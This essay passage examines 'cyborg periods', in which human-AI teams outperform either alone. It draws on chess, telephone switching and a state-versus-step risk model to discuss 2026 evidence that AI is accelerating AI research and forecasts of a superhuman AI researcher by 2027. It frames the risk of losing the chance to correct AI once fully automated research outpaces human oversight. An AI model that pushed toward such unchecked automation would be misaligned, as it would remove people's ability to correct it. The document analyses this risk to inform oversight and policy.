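Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, divide the history of each field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI together outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI does about as well without people as with them, or better. Kulveit and Hadshar think global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades. They add that some fields may never reach an AI period, while others may jump straight to it.

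These periods are defined by who performs best and the interim phase by who does the work, so a task can reach the AI period while people are still doing it. For example, Dell'Acqua's recruiters still made every decision, but they did worse with the 85% accurate AI than it would have done alone.

A reader of the essay suggested defining the periods by how best to spend a fixed budget. The whole budget should go to people in the human period and to AI in the AI period. In the cyborg period, the best split includes both, even if the price of either changes tenfold. Researchers could track this split in real budgets. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer per month. If a developer costs $15,000 a month (an invented figure), that is about 5% of the combined budget.

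Kulveit and Hadshar argue that the order in which fields change matters, because progress in one affects the others. If AI first makes people better at reaching agreements, governments and companies may be able to agree on limits before AI research is fully automated. If AI research changes first, they may not have time. Another safe order would be to automate research on making AI do what people intend before automating AI research in general. Speeding up some fields relative to others could therefore be very valuable.

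Kulveit and Hadshar also expect people to make the most important decisions about AI during cyborg periods, because human-AI teams will then be more powerful than people alone ever were, and it may be too late to change course once AI is clearly more powerful than people. This is a reason to use the interim phase well, but they support the argument with imagined sequences of events and doubt that anyone can predict the real one.

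### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a chess program. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Both men could now check their tactics by computer, which cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage. But no computer played alone, so the match couldn't show whether the players improved on their programs.

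An online tournament in 2005 was a better test, because it was open to people, computers and any combination of them. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov credited their success to their skill at directing their machines. He also wrote that Hydra, a specialised chess machine, was no match for a strong player with a laptop. So people could still improve on a computer's play eight years after Deep Blue's victory.

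It is hard to say when human partners stopped improving on chess engines' play. Readers of *Cyborg Periods* disagreed over whether people still add anything in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Some of the evidence that they do came from a 2016 interview. One reader pointed out that a person can always play the move the engine suggests, so a team never has to do worse than its engine. Another replied that spending money on more hardware would now add more strength than a human partner does, which puts chess in the AI period on the budget test. The best players also draw most of their games, which leaves little for a person to improve.

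In chess, human partners could still improve AI's play for at least eight years after AI beat the best human players, and perhaps for nearly twenty. Few obstacles outside the game could have prolonged this period, because a game quickly shows who played better, a bad move injures nobody, and no other job depends on it. AI is now improving faster, so the same gap in ability might close in much less time.

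### Telephone switching

Telephone operators once connected every call by hand. Inventors had a machine for the job by March 1889, but the telephone company AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in June 1978. Operators and machines shared the work for nearly 60 years, starting 30 years after the invention.

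Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, examined why AT&T was slow to replace its telephone operators. The company had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew by the 1900s that hand switching was reaching its limits. But almost everything else in the business, including prices, billing and customer service, had developed around the operators. AT&T had to adapt both the machines and its organisation before automation was profitable.

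After that, the cost in small towns slowed adoption. A network of 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, while one of 100,000 has about 5 billion. Because operators' work was more complex in larger networks, automatic switching saved a great deal there but very little in villages. It spread as the machines improved and towns grew. Feigenbaum and Gross considered the Depression and the Second World War as explanations, but these interruptions were too short to account for the delay. The small exchanges resemble the small firms in Li and colleagues' model, for which automation costs more than it saves.

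Around 1940, participants in Congressional hearings raised the prospect of a completely mechanised telephone service within a few years, but full mechanisation took nearly four decades.

An industry can take a long time to automate even if each place spends little time in the risky interim phase. AT&T's transition took 60 years, but the island switched to dialling all at once, at midnight. If other exchanges switched the same way, each town's calls went almost directly from operators to machines while the company as a whole was partly automated for decades.

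Not all technologies spread this slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross note that farmers quickly adopted hybrid corn, and doctors antibiotics, because they hardly had to change how they worked. An AI that detects fraudulent payments can likewise fit into a bank's existing process. One that replaces the person who coordinates ten colleagues will probably take much longer to adopt, even if both work equally well.

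### When hurrying helps

If a disaster has the same chance *h* of happening in each year of the interim phase, and the phase lasts *T* years, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

A 2% yearly risk comes to about 18% over ten years, while a 6% yearly risk comes to about 12% over two. Hurrying through the interim phase can therefore reduce the total risk even if it triples the yearly risk, but only if it shortens the phase enough. At 6% a year, the total passes 18% after about three years and three months, so cutting the phase from ten years to four would increase the total risk. As a rough rule for small risks, hurrying helps if it shortens the phase by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

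That rule covers only what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called state risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, as the risk of a crash grows with every mile a bored driver supervises a car. A step risk comes from the move into a new situation, such as letting an AI act without supervision for the first time. Bostrom compared a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

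Time spent in the phase can even reduce the step risk if people use it to prepare. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − step risk after *T* years).

Suppose, using invented figures, that moving to full automation immediately has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and that every two years of preparation halves that chance.

| Years before the step | Step risk | Total risk at 2% a year | Total risk at 6% a year |
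|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 13.6% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 13.6% | 32.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 18.8% | 46.5% |

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the step risk by more than the risk the year adds. The best time to take the step is after a little under four years if waiting adds 2% a year, and after about ten months if it adds 6%. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the step risk stays at 20% and every year of waiting raises the total risk.

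Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily reduce state risk. If disasters come from new AI models rather than from the passage of time, doubling the pace doubles the risk per year and halves the number of years, so the state risk stays the same. But people have only half as long to prepare. In the 2% column, shortening a four-year phase to two years in this way would raise the total risk from 12.4% to 17%.

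The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when the interim phase does. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with AI still misses some cancers, and if AI alone misses more than radiologists and AI did together, ending the phase early means more missed cancers every year.

State risk seems to matter most for cars. Each mile adds a small chance of a crash, and Waymo could go driverless one city at a time and stop if it went badly. This favours a short supervised phase. The argument is much weaker where full automation is hard to reverse, which is the main worry about AI research.

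### How far AI has taken over AI research

AI research is now clearly in its interim phase, which AI may help to shorten by speeding up work on its successors. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

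METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He says METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

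In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model makes them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. A large speedup on some tasks can still be compatible with a much smaller one overall. If AI did 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go only 1.7 times as fast. People would then be the bottleneck, as they seem to be in software releases.

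The doubling may be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly on the rest. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Outsiders can't judge this well, because Anthropic's public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on that model, it found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. According to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, the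 other 88% or so needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. People also checked every change before release, so even the delegated changes were only partly automated.

The two companies' results differ less than they seem to. DeepMind's index of model quality rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, though the speedup could be due to chance. DeepMind attributes Argon's high score to investment and computing power.

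At the end of November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that he told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement (AI helping to develop its successors) had contributed to faster releases and better models. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he gave no details of the method and also credited investments from six or seven months earlier. He may have been describing progress since September, but his remarks are weaker evidence than the October figures, even though those rest partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

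DeepMind's two figures for the share of delegated changes also reveal little about when the phase will end. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it reaches 100% in early 2035. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it reaches 100% in August 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at both ends, it passes 90% in early 2030. All three projections fit the data perfectly because a curve of each type can be drawn through the two points.

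### Forecasts for AI research

The best-known forecast of a short interim phase is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

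Their main evidence is METR's study, from which they estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. They then use several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only the runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
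| Extending the growth in how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on recent figures from Anthropic. If those figures are misleading, the methods that use them will all be wrong together. At the bottom of METR's range, for example, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7. The earliest date deserves particular caution because, less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November at less than 4%. Keeping only the matching runs therefore means relying on cases that were very unlikely under the model.

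The group's forecasts have also moved a long way in both directions. In January 2026 it did not expect AI to code autonomously until the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. By April one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his middle estimate for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts should change with new evidence, but swings of several years within one year suggest that the next report could move the date again.

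Even if the forecast is right, the interim phase in AI research wouldn't necessarily end in 2027. Lifland and colleagues define AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather have only them than only the best human researchers. This definition compares AI alone with people alone and leaves out teams of both. Chess programs reached the equivalent point around 1997, but in 2005 people working with programs could still outperform programs alone. The equivalent period in AI research could be far shorter, but nobody has measured what human researchers would add to such an AI.

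Some forecasters expect slower change, though the difference has become small. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may completely fail to reach that goal.

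Experts have also disagreed about a more basic question, whether full automation of AI research is on its way. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed this. Some observers saw AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's results weaken that view, at least for Anthropic.

Slow adoption across the economy could also prolong the interim phase. In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that the world's enormous inertia would delay full social change. AI's abilities have since overtaken the cautious forecasts of that time, but that doesn't show that society will adopt AI quickly. Telephone switching machines, for example, worked decades before they paid for themselves in small towns, and AT&T didn't finish installing them until 1978.

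Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down because they think nobody is on track to make a superhuman AI researcher do what people intend. In Bostrom's terms, they worry more about the transition to such a system (a "step risk") than about continuing to live with today's AI (a "state risk"). A pause would prolong the risks of today's AI, so it would reduce total risk only if researchers used the time to make the transition safer.

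### What could prolong the phase

Even after AI can work alone, people may stay involved because partial automation can remain the cheapest arrangement for small firms and unusual tasks. Reorganising work around AI also takes time, even where AI is cheap.

Liability can lead a firm to keep a professional who prevents no harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI errors cause an expected loss of $10 a case. If a professional signs off each case, their insurer pays $7 and the firm pays $3. Removing the professional would save the firm $4 a case in wages but leave it to pay the full $10, so it keeps them. Patients or customers are no safer, because the sign-off only changes who pays. If the law made the firm pay for the whole loss with or without a professional, the firm would keep one only if they prevented at least $4 of harm a case.

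People may also prefer human judgement, or decide together to keep it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. In the US Congress, Representative Ro Khanna has announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, according to iXBT. We can't use forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown to judge whether any of these efforts will succeed.

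The law already requires human involvement in some fields. The EU's data protection rules, which have applied since 2018, give people a right not to face purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override them and stop them. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

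A July 2026 amendment postponed these oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI could replace the best human researchers around the first of these dates. AI research isn't on the high-risk list, so the duties wouldn't by themselves keep people involved in the field where forecasters expect the fastest change.

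Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to check every case. A bank might comply with one trained supervisor who watches thousands of automated loan decisions and can halt the system, which is close to full automation. A stricter rule would keep more people at work but couldn't ensure that they pay attention, and human supervision tends to weaken over time. If supervisors overruled a good AI as often as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, requiring a human decision in every case would add errors. Regulators could check whether it does by comparing a random sample of supervised decisions with what the AI would have decided alone.
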